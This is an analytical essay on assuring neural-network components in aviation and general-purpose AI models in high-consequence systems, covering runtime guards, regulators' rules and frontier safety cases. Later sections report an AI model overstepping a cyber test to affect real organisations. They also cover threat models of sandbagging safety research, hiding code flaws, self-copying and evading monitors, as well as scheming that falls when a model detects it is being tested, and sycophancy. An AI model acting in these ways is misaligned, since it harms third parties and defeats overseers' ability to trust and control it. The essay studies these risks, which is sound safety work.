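The guard doesn't depend on why the autopilot commands a climb or how often it issues bad commands. It excludes stalls caused by the autopilot's commands, assuming that the figures for the wings, sensors and gusts are right. Ice on the wings can lower the stalling angle, for instance, so the operator would have to keep the drone out of icing conditions or detect the ice.

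A guard can also cause harm. If the drone is flying towards a hill, the autopilot may be right to pull up steeply, but a guard with a generous margin for gusts would prevent it. A guard can act on a false reading too, as MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX. The drone's guard could take the middle reading from three sensors, so that one faulty sensor could not make it force the nose down.

Engineers can look for such problems with systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for identifying when each control action would be unsafe and what could cause it. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) applied it to a neural-network autopilot with a guard, on an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. They examined interactions with the ground station and the lead pilot as well as those inside the aircraft, because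 a guard can work as designed and still surprise the people working with the aircraft.

Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that guards work well in aviation, but doubt that a learned function can meet all the usual conditions. If the guard needs level A, the function behind it still needs at least level C. The guard must also detect every failure of the function under all operating conditions, and the function must be unable to disable the guard. Separate hardware can protect the guard, but it is much less clear that anyone can develop a learned function to level C or build a guard that detects all its failures. If the guard also receives images that the network's own software has cleaned up, that software must be developed as rigorously as the guard.

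### Guards that have to see

The stall guard is simple because an instrument directly measures the quantity it checks. A guard for the runway finder would need the runway's location, which the network is there to find.

Engineers can avoid part of this difficulty by dividing the guard's work. In safety-argument templates for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish guards for the environment, the component's health and the component's behaviour. A health guard might check that images are arriving on time. A behaviour guard might reject an answer that moves the runway 200 metres sideways between two images. Neither of these guards has to recognise a runway, but a low sun could make the network give the same wrong position in every image, and that answer would pass both checks.

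A guard could instead check whether each image resembles the training data. Fenn and colleagues point out that many such guards are themselves learned, so engineers would have to assure a second network. Another proposal is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty and substitute a cautious value when the uncertainty is high. For instance, if the estimate of how slippery the road is were uncertain, a car could assume that the road is icy. This fails when the network is wrong but reports low uncertainty. Other researchers proved how much to enlarge the box that a network draws around an obstacle so that the box always contains the whole obstacle. The proof covers detections as accurate as those in training, but not obstacles that the network misses completely, because they have no box to enlarge.

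#### Diverse channels

A guard can use different sources of information from those used by the component it monitors. For a landing, it could compare the network's output with a satellite position and a stored map of the runway, neither of which depends on the light. Engineers can add further layers, such as radar and a pilot, an approach they call defence in depth. Each layer helps only against failures whose causes do not also affect that layer.

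The objection is that the guard may perceive its surroundings less well than the network does. Fenn and colleagues report an argument by Susmit Jha and others that the main system will surely have better resources for perception than the guard. They would rather have the guard use the same sensors, but then glare on a camera could cause errors in both. With separate sensors, the guard may often be wrong when it disagrees with the network. A guard that checks one answer per second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Each alarm would hand control to a backup that may be less capable than the network.

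#### Narrow operating domains

Engineers can also forbid the use of a component in conditions where it performs badly. The permitted conditions are called its operational design domain. A low sun is easy to exclude, because a computer can calculate the sun's position from the date, time and place alone. The guard could switch off the runway finder whenever the sun was low and within, say, 15 degrees of the runway's direction. The inputs of HCAS are even easier to check, because they are numbers, and comparing each one with its permitted range detects every situation outside the domain.

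This works only for conditions that someone has thought of and can measure. Fog has a measurable effect on visibility, but nobody can list everything that might cause errors in interpreting a camera image. Fenn and colleagues consider it problematic to define the domain completely for any component that interprets its surroundings. An aircraft may also leave the domain in flight, so it needs another way to land or enough fuel to go elsewhere. A runway finder that works only in clear weather is also unavailable in poor visibility, when pilots most need it.

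#### Limited authority

A component can do less damage if the rest of the system limits what its answers can change. Suppose an aircraft follows a satellite-guided path to a runway 45 metres wide, and the runway finder may shift the path by at most 10 metres. If the satellite position is off by up to 3 metres and the wheels extend 5 metres from the aircraft's centre, the outermost wheel can be at most

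10 + 3 + 5 = 18 metres from the centreline

If the aircraft follows the path accurately, even the network's worst possible output cannot put the wheels off the side of the runway, because the edge is 22.5 metres away. This argument does not depend on the network's error rate. Of the ways to guard a vision component, this comes closest to excluding the hazard.

Limiting a component's authority does not protect against a failure to act. If a collision-avoidance network wrongly outputs "clear of conflict", it commands no turn, so limiting its turns would not help. Small actions can also add up, as MCAS's repeated movements of the tail did, so the limit has to apply to their total effect. A limit also reduces the component's benefit. A runway finder that can move the flight path by only 10 metres cannot correct a 50-metre error in the aircraft's satellite position.

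### Proofs written by AI

Proof used to be among the most expensive ways to check software because specialists had to spell out every step in enough detail for a computer to verify. AI systems became much better at this work in 2026, when they wrote long machine-checked proofs of open problems in mathematics. Such a proof can be accepted without trusting the AI, because a comparatively small conventional program checks each step and rejects any that does not follow. This checker guards a learned component, but its task is much easier than that of a guard in an aircraft because it does not need to sense its surroundings.

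Easier proofs should help most where engineers already know exactly what they want to prove. The stall guard is a small program whose requirement is a formula, so an AI could plausibly prove that the guard never passes on a command that breaks the limit. An AI could also help extend a Safety Net from grid points to the spaces between them, which Damour and colleagues did for only a small part of the problem.

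A theorem about collisions would be worth more than one about agreement with a table. It might state that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other if the pilot responds within five seconds and the other aircraft turns no faster than a given rate. The proof would cover the hazard itself, so mistakes in the table's values would no longer matter. Christensen and colleagues note that Julian and Kochenderfer proved avoidance properties for HCAS and VCAS-type networks in 2019. If such proofs took fewer resources, it could become practical to attempt one for the full system, with less restrictive assumptions about the other aircraft.

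Some proofs may still be out of reach. A proof about a large network may have to cover an enormous number of cases unless the network has some structure that shortens the proof, and Gross and colleagues had this problem even with very small networks. An AI may find patterns that people miss, but it cannot prove a false claim. If the runway finder sometimes misses a runway, the best possible result of trying to prove that it never does is an example of the failure. Engineers could use the example to retrain the network or restrict its use, but the example would not exclude the hazard.

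Even if proofs took no effort, engineers would still have to specify what to prove, and they have no complete specification for the runway finder. A more modest theorem might be that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never moves the reported runway by more than two pixels. That could be useful, but a low sun changes the image far more. The theorem would also be true of a network that always reports the same wrong location.

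An AI can propose specifications as well, but no program can check them against what people need. Suppose it writes "whenever the guard detects another aircraft, it orders a turn" and proves that the software does this. A guard that never detects anything would satisfy this requirement. A reader might notice the flaw in one sentence but could easily miss it in a 1,000-line specification. Similarly, a correct proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes.

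Making proofs easier to produce could also influence what jobs designers give to learned components. Instead of letting a network steer a drone directly, they could have it propose a route, which a conventional program would then check against a terrain map and the drone's turning limits. An AI could help to prove that the program never accepts a route that passes too close to the mapped ground. This proof would hold however large or opaque the network was, because it would not depend on how the network chose the route. It would depend on the map being accurate, so someone would still have to add new obstacles such as radio masts.

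## What aviation regulators ask of learned components

A manufacturer that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft has to agree with a regulator on what evidence is enough to certify it. Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished general rules. EASA is writing a general framework first, while the FAA is working out its requirements through individual projects.

### The European rules so far

EASA sets out its expectations in concept papers, which are not binding in themselves, but the agency can make them binding for a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing standards do not cover. Manufacturers had proposed embedding neural networks in their systems, and the condition requires these manufacturers to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

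The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, obliges EASA to build the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, under rulemaking task RMT.0742, and took comments until 10 March 2026. The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal is supposed to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026, EASA had still not responded to the comments on the first, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

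In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from stored knowledge. It also covers systems that operate with little or no human involvement.

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The sub-levels below follow *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the draft's opening chapters. The examples are invented.

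| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision | Sorting sensor data for later analysis |
| 1 | The AI informs a person (1A) or helps them choose (1B), and the person decides | Marking the runway on a display |
| 2 | The AI acts under human oversight, towards the person's goal (2A) or a shared one (2B) | Lining up with the runway while the pilot watches |
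| 3 | The AI has full authority, with a person on call (3A) or nobody involved (3B) | Landing a cargo drone |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on how much harm a failure could do. A network that only marks the runway on a display is at Level 1. But if pilots had to rely on that display to land in fog, a wrong position could be catastrophic, and the function would need assurance level A.

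### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. On the way down they refine requirements into a design and then into code, and on the way up they test each stage against the matching requirements. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. For a runway finder, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers derive the network's requirements from the safety assessment and define the conditions it must handle.
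2. They collect and label images, check them against those conditions, and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and final testing.
3. They train the network, freeze it, and measure its performance on the test images.
4. They convert the frozen network into software for the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
5. They test the network on that computer, then test the whole system against the original requirements.

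The fourth step is necessary because developers train networks on powerful machines, while an aircraft's computer has less capacity and may round numbers differently. Changing the aircraft's computer later would also require a new analysis.

EASA calls this work learning assurance. Its definition extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process and also requires the component to handle new inputs.

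Some methods from conventional software do not carry over to learned components, such as checking that tests exercise every statement or decision in a program. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all its units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. They work for the manufacturers Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

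### Data, operating conditions and error bounds

Applicants must show that their data are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. They must also document how they produced each version of the model, so that an investigator can trace a strange result back to its cause, such as a batch of mislabelled images.

The operational design domain partly replaces the missing link between requirements and code, because engineers can show that an input was within the conditions they had declared and tested. According to Stefani (2026), EASA expects applicants to show that they have verified the system across all relevant conditions in the domain.

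This standard is hard to meet. If ten conditions matter, such as visibility and the height of the sun, and developers divide each into ten ranges, there are 10 billion combinations, too many to collect even one image of each. EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the domain, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026), which proposes a standard table for doing so.

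Such a table can still reveal real problems. If it has rows for the sun's height and direction, developers will notice when they have no images with a low sun behind the runway.

EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which are numerical limits on how much worse a network could do on new inputs than on the data its developers used. Developers can get a bound by testing the frozen network on new images. If it gets 20 of 10,000 wrong, its true error rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the images are independent and representative.

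Another way is to start from the training error and allow for how flexible the network is. One standard formula holds with probability 1 − δ:

error in service ≤ error in training + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of independent training images and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, so ln N is about 22 million. With a million images, the formula allows the error rate to be 333 percentage points higher in service than in training, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing that gap to one percentage point would take about 110 billion images. Researchers have tighter formulas, and EASA has funded work on practical methods. But a network could meet a bound on its average error and still fail whenever the sun is low.

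A network is robust if small disturbances, such as camera noise, do not change its output much and it behaves acceptably in abnormal situations. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can cover a very large range of inputs. They see this as a reason to use formal proofs.

EASA also wants explanations suited to each audience. Engineers and investigators need technical detail, while a pilot needs something brief enough to use in flight. If nobody can fully explain the model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures.

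Finally, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only if they have no parts at assurance level A or B and were trained on examples with known answers before entering service. Developers also can't claim a lower assurance level for a neural network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

These demands affect the hazard in different ways:

| Demand | Effect |
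|---|---|
| Good data, and records of how developers produced the model | Requires good process |
| Test performance and generalisation bounds | Limits an average error rate |
| Robustness to small disturbances | Excludes a specific mistake if engineers can prove it, and otherwise limits its rate |
| No learning in service | Excludes changes in behaviour caused by new data |
| Use only within declared conditions | Excludes errors outside them, if the system detects every departure |
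| No parts at level A or B | Excludes hazardous and catastrophic effects, if engineers have classified the failures correctly |
| Explanations, human oversight and monitoring | Controls the hazard |

None of them rules out the most important mistake a runway finder can make, which is missing a runway in permitted conditions. The restriction on assurance levels comes closest to excluding an accident, but it does so by limiting what the network is used for, without necessarily making the network more reliable.

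### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* commits the agency to using existing rules wherever they work and to starting with applications that can do little harm. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will be for learned AI. If existing methods are inadequate, the FAA and the applicant agree on new ones for that project and record them in an issue paper.

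Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computing power. It chose this function as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and the software needs only assurance level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training and its test results to the FAA. The two then agreed on a method for showing compliance, and the FAA approved the issue paper. That approval covers what evidence Collins must supply, but not the finished equipment.

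The altitude function is also much easier to check than a runway finder, because Collins already had an algorithm for the same task. Engineers can use that algorithm to generate reference answers for as many inputs as they have time to run.

The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model itself. They would have to state, for example, how closely its outputs match the expected ones, what error to expect in service, how confident they are in that figure, and how much a small change in the input changes the output. They would also need data covering the whole range of valid inputs. Most of these requirements concern error rates.

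The FAA uses "unintended behavior" to mean the model's output when an input falls outside the operational design domain. A guard that blocked all such inputs would therefore exclude unintended behaviour in this sense. But if the network missed a runway in clear weather, within its domain, the FAA would treat the miss as part of the expected error.

The European and American approaches differ less in practice than in principle. EASA has also handled early projects individually, through special conditions, and both agencies are starting with fixed models in less critical roles.

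### A joint standard, still in draft

DO-178C became the usual way to show compliance for software because regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept it. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on an equivalent for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The new standard uses the same W-shaped process as EASA's papers. Its first version will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on what to require at A and B.

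The committee circulated a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish it in June 2026, while EUROCAE listed a target of 31 December 2026. They do not appear to have published it yet. The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules. Without a shared standard, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network.

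It is also unclear how many learned components have passed certification. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of the year. In September, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities an overview that describes guidance, proposals and research but no approved system, though it was not meant as a list of approvals.

One candidate, which EASA studied with the Swiss company Daedalean, is a system that uses cameras to detect other aircraft. Their report, *CoDANN II*, considers how to combine a network with conventional tracking software and how to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It is not clear whether EASA has since certified such a system. The case for certifying a system that only alerts the pilot should be fairly easy to make, because the pilot can still spot an aircraft that the network misses. That argument weakens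 if pilots come to trust the system and look outside less often.

### Good process and absent faults

The main criticism of learning assurance is that it uses the methods of conventional software assurance without the knowledge that makes them convincing. Developers of a runway-finding network could follow the W-shaped process perfectly, with flawless labels and complete records, and still have little reason to believe that the network has no faults.

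Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the joint standard emphasises how developers build a model, because the agency wants evidence about the model that will fly. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025) warns that AI may present risks that are hard to quantify in a safety case, and says it cannot yet prescribe a solution that does not rely on the design of the surrounding system.

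The regulators' answer is to keep learned components out of roles that require such knowledge. Using the approximate failure limits for each severity class, the testing needed for 95% confidence, with no failures, is:

| Assurance level | Limit per flight hour | Test hours needed | Time with 100 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 days |
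| B | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| A | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

At levels C and D, a manufacturer could in principle show by testing alone that failures are rare enough, without claiming that the network has no faults. The tests would still have to represent real flights, but they would be short enough to be practical. Regulators say they stop at level C because experience is limited and accepted methods are lacking. Level C also seems a sensible limit given how much testing the stricter levels would require.

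Monitoring in service also works better at these levels. EASA wants systems to record data so that manufacturers can detect declining performance and investigate incidents. In a fleet that flies a million hours a year, a component that fails once in 100,000 hours will give engineers about ten failures a year to study. A component that fails once in a billion hours will probably never fail in the fleet's lifetime.

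However, this approach depends on classifying failures correctly. Boeing's classification of unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight corresponds to level C, so a rule against learned components at levels A and B would not have excluded a learned component from that role. The approach also relies on people to catch mistakes. EASA acknowledges that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover.

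### Advanced automation and credit for safety benefits

Level 3 systems cannot rely on a pilot's constant attention. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft concept paper proposes two substitutes. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This helps only if the system detects the problem, and a network that assigns high confidence to a wrong output may not. In delegated oversight, an independent system acts as a runtime guard. This task is very demanding because the guard must detect what an attentive person would have noticed.

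The draft acknowledges that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system, and aims for bounded and managed uncertainty. It also proposes giving credit for a "net safety benefit". Suppose a traffic-detection system would prevent eight collisions over the life of a fleet but cause one through false alarms. Certification has traditionally considered only the collision the system would cause. Under the proposal, an EASA board could also count the eight it would prevent and lower the required assurance level by one step, though not for the most catastrophic failures and not below a fixed minimum.

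This would bring some risk minimisation into certification. It could also open new roles to learned components. If EASA kept its ban on levels A and B, a function that would normally need level B might become acceptable at level C.

The credit would depend on the applicant's own estimate of rare events, and the applicant would benefit from a high figure. The draft allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data without affecting them. These could measure how often the network misses an aircraft or raises a false alarm, but not how pilots would react to the alarms, because the pilots would never receive them.

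## General-purpose AI models in high-consequence systems

A runway finder has one task, so engineers can list most of the ways it could contribute to an accident. A general-purpose model has no fixed task. A large language model, which is a network trained on a vast amount of text, may both summarise maintenance records and write software. If it can also run programs or use websites, it is called an agent. Engineers have to identify a hazard before they can exclude it, and nobody can write a complete list of hazards for a model like this.

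Some of those hazards arise without any failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that a model's capabilities can cause harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Testing whether the model's answers are correct would not reveal this hazard, because it comes from correct answers.

### Safe use of AI and safe AI

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange systems by how much they depend on AI. A self-driving car contains a lot of conventional engineering. A logistics system may depend more on AI, but it has a definite purpose, so engineers can work out the possible harms and how dependable each part must be. Other systems are little more than a wrapper around a language model, and those that depend on AI most are generic models given only some instructions and perhaps control of a computer.

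As the share of AI grows, developers tend to move from "safe use of AI", building a system that stays safe when the model is wrong, to "safe AI", making the model itself trustworthy. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is backwards. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and rely on the rest of the system for safety, using monitors, separate compartments, diverse checkers and fail-safe mechanisms.

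Their main reason is that a language model produces its good and bad answers in the same way. Further training suppresses many of the bad ones, but a model has a huge number of defects that each rarely cause a bad answer. In a hypothetical model, 100,000 defects that each cause one bad answer in 10 million requests would together cause a bad answer to one request in 100. Finding and fixing 1,000 of them would remove only 1% of the bad answers.

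An engineer who does not rely on the model for safety has to assume that any answer could be the worst possible one, then show that the system remains safe. This works well when a conventional program can check the answer, as it can with a delivery schedule. For some other tasks, engineers can run several copies of the model on slightly different inputs and compare the results. This comparison may expose bias, but not a mistake that all the copies make.

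The approach is much harder to apply to a generic agent. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is difficult to specify for open-ended office work, and that the checker will probably need AI too. They want such checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. That may be possible, since checking a task can be easier than doing it, but the same shortage of evidence about rare failures makes this hard to demonstrate.

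### When outside checks run out

The opposing view is that a capable model with wide authority must itself be trustworthy, because outside checks cannot cover everything it does. For example, a model that manages a company's computers might be able to run any command. A guard can block the command that deletes the backups, but the model could get the same result with a script, a change to the storage settings or an email asking an employee to delete them. To catch all of these, the guard would have to work out the purpose of each series of actions, which takes about as much skill as the model has.

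In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network, but left it connected to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. It was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. The model's own restraint was clearly inadequate, and its testers had not foreseen what it would do. But AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests, and a model without a connection cannot reach outsiders whatever it attempts.

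Bloomfield and Rushby go too far when they call aligning opaque models (training them to act as their developers intend) an intractable problem and urge people to stop trying. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer is worth having even if the safety argument does not rely on it. They also wrote in October 2025 that the urgent danger came from systems only a little more powerful than those of the time. Models that solved famous open problems a year later are much more powerful than that, and more capable models are better at finding gaps in a guard.

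The opposing view is therefore right that a model with very wide authority must be trustworthy, but that doesn't mean anyone can currently show that a model is trustworthy enough. If engineers can limit a model's effects, they can check those limits, and safe use is the better basis for a high-consequence system. Otherwise, neither approach offers an adequate argument yet, and the cautious choice is to give the model less authority.

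### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part framework that aims to replace trust in an AI's safety with proof. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

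For a chemical reactor, the world model could be a set of equations for heat and pressure. The specification might require the pressure to stay below a limit, and the verifier would have to prove that a proposed sequence of valve movements keeps it there. The AI that proposed the sequence could be completely opaque. This is an attractive way to use a powerful model, and it is similar to using the program that checks a drone's route against a map.

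It is much less clear how the framework would apply to a conversational model. The world model would have to predict what readers do with an answer, and the specification would have to define harm. The same instructions for making a pesticide may help a farmer or a poisoner.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also expect formal methods to struggle with general-purpose networks, since people have long doubted that these methods are practical even for more modest software. AI that writes proofs weakens this objection, but it does not help with an incomplete world model. A tiny calculated probability means little if the analysts may have left something out, as with Hansson's unsinkable ship. This is a reason to use the framework for narrow, well-understood processes first.

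### The arguments in developers' safety cases

Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models, have started to write safety cases for them. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues influenced much of this work. It describes four types of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, and that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

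Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the first three. One part concerns misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The table sorts four of its main claims by type.

| Type of argument | Claim in Anthropic's report | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model could not do it | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | A more capable model, or one that hides its ability |
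| Trustworthiness: the model would not do it | Unknown severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Bad behaviour that appears only outside tests |
| Control: something would stop it | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A gap in monitoring |
| Completeness: the list of dangers is long enough | Threat modelling is sufficient | A danger that nobody listed |

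The lack of a fixed task causes the most trouble for the completeness claim. Anthropic lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe, including a model that quietly does poor work on safety research, hides flaws in code to help later models, or copies itself to outside computers. The list is useful, but no amount of work on these eight would show that there are no others.

#### "The model cannot do this"

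An inability argument is a form of exclusion. If a model does not know how to design a weapon, it cannot help with one however often people ask. Developers might try to create this inability by removing dangerous material from the training data, which is close to Kletz's principle that what you don't have can't leak. Feakins and colleagues think the data are too vast for this to work completely. A model with internet access might also look up what its developers removed.

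Most inability arguments rely on weaker evidence, namely that the model failed when testers tried to get it to do something dangerous. It might have succeeded with a better prompt or extra tools, and the next model may succeed without either. Unlike helium's inertness, the inability is also something the developer is working to remove, since the skills that make an agent useful for research or programming overlap with the dangerous ones.

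Tests can stop being informative as models improve. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from AI that automates AI research as low, but less confidently, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

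#### "We cut the rate from over 10% to under 1%"

Scheming is when a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to reduce scheming by training models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Feakins and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from over 10% to under 1%, and describe it as an implicit argument for risk reduction.

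That is a large improvement. If a service gave a model 100,000 opportunities a day to act covertly, and the tests were representative, the number of covert acts would fall from over 10,000 a day to under 1,000. The expected harm would fall by the same factor only if the remaining acts were no worse than those the training had prevented. If the measured rate is above zero, the fault is present, so an engineer can no longer predict a long period without failures based on confidence that the fault is absent.

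The tests may also overstate how much the training reduces covert acts in ordinary use. OpenAI and Apollo found that the trained models more often recognised that someone was testing them, and that this recognition itself made covert acts less frequent.

#### What frontier safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues object that most frontier safety cases begin too late. The developer finishes a model, finds nothing unacceptable in tests and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. They want developers to try to eliminate each hazard first, then reduce the risk from any they can't eliminate, record the remaining risk and keep reviewing it after release.

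An example from Feakins and colleagues shows how little elimination may achieve. For knowledge about weapons, they consider the training data, conclude that developers cannot remove the hazard completely, and add two rounds of training to discourage harmful answers. Someone must then accept the residual risk. This process is more orderly than testing at the end, but it still gives no reason to expect the finished network to be free of the fault. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive detailed safety requirements.

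One proposal is to use ALARP for harms so large that their severity seems infinite, such as human extinction. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate, and a developer would have to keep adding measures as long as they reduced the risk at all. ALARP can guide the decision only after someone has put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a separate limit on its probability.

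### METR's review of Anthropic's report

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what is needed to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

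The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. Given these conditions, the review's criticisms of the company are stronger evidence than its agreement.

A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on limited capabilities. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage very low but not negligible. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted the same rating for Opus 4.6, basing its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record can support confidence in the same model for a few more weeks, but not much confidence in its successor. By August, Anthropic had raised its own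 risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

The structure of Anthropic's argument makes the inability claim especially important. In simplified form, the company estimates

expected harm = P(misalignment) × P(safeguards fail to stop it) × harm if nothing stops it

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. A model with this ability could hide its misalignment from testers and later evade monitoring, so the first two factors share a cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it does, suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 10% and the chance that monitoring misses it is 90%. If it does not, suppose those chances are 0.5% and 5%. The averages are then about 1% and 9%. Multiplying them gives about 0.09%, but the correct chance of both is 0.47%, roughly five times as high. Nearly all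 of that chance comes from the 5% chance that the inability claim is false.

Safeguards can also be missing without anyone noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, or about 8,000 hours. Aviation regularly checks for such hidden failures, and AI developers could do the same by sending test requests that the classifiers should block.

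### A model that advises plant operators

A company that wants to use a general-purpose model in a chemical plant cannot rely only on the developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The Flixborough explosion killed 28 people, so a safety case that uses their definition might not cover a similar accident.

Suppose the plant runs a reaction that gives off heat, and operators control it by adjusting the cooling and the flow of chemicals. The company installs a model that reads live measurements and answers the operators' questions. A one-way data link carries the measurements to the model, with no physical path back, and the model has no internet connection.

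This excludes several hazards. The model cannot open a valve, silence an alarm or change a shutdown limit. If someone hides a malicious instruction in a maintenance document, the model may write something misleading, but it still cannot operate the equipment. An inspector can confirm this by examining the equipment, without knowing how the model works. But the exclusion ends if someone creates another route from the model to the equipment. For example, if engineers copy code written by the model into the control system, the model can influence the valves even though no cable connects it to them.

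The model can also affect the valves through the operators. Suppose that the operators get 1 in 1,000 important decisions wrong without the model, and that the model gives wrong advice on 1 in 500. The table shows how often they would act on wrong advice, assuming they otherwise follow the model correctly.

| Share of wrong advice that operators catch | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
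| 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 625 |

The model makes the plant safer if operators stay alert, even though it is wrong twice as often as they are. If they come to trust it and catch only a fifth of its mistakes, the plant would be safer without it. A more accurate model would help, but would also give operators less practice at catching mistakes. At one error in 5,000, an operator who asks 2,000 questions a year would see a wrong answer only once every two and a half years.

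Models also tend to agree with the people who use them, a tendency known as sycophancy. Feakins and colleagues note that training on human ratings can increase it and that a developer may decide to accept it. Sycophancy is mostly a nuisance in casual conversation, but in a control room, a model may agree with an operator who wrongly blames a rising temperature on a faulty sensor and asks for a second opinion.

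The company can still exclude some of the consequences of bad advice. If the vessel can withstand a runaway reaction, as in Hendershot's example, it will not burst even if the operators follow the worst possible advice. But engineers need to recheck the highest pressure that the operators could cause. The engineers may have left out some combinations of settings because no sensible operator would choose them, and a fluent model could persuade a sensible operator to choose them.

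Where the vessel is not strong enough, the plant depends on an automatic shutdown system, which is a control. If the system fails once in 1,000 demands and operators need it once in ten years, the expected accident rate is one in 10,000 years. If bad advice from the model makes them need it once a year, the rate rises to one in 1,000 years, even though the system is as reliable as before. The model might also advise operators to bypass the shutdown system. The company could require an engineer who does not use the model to approve every bypass.

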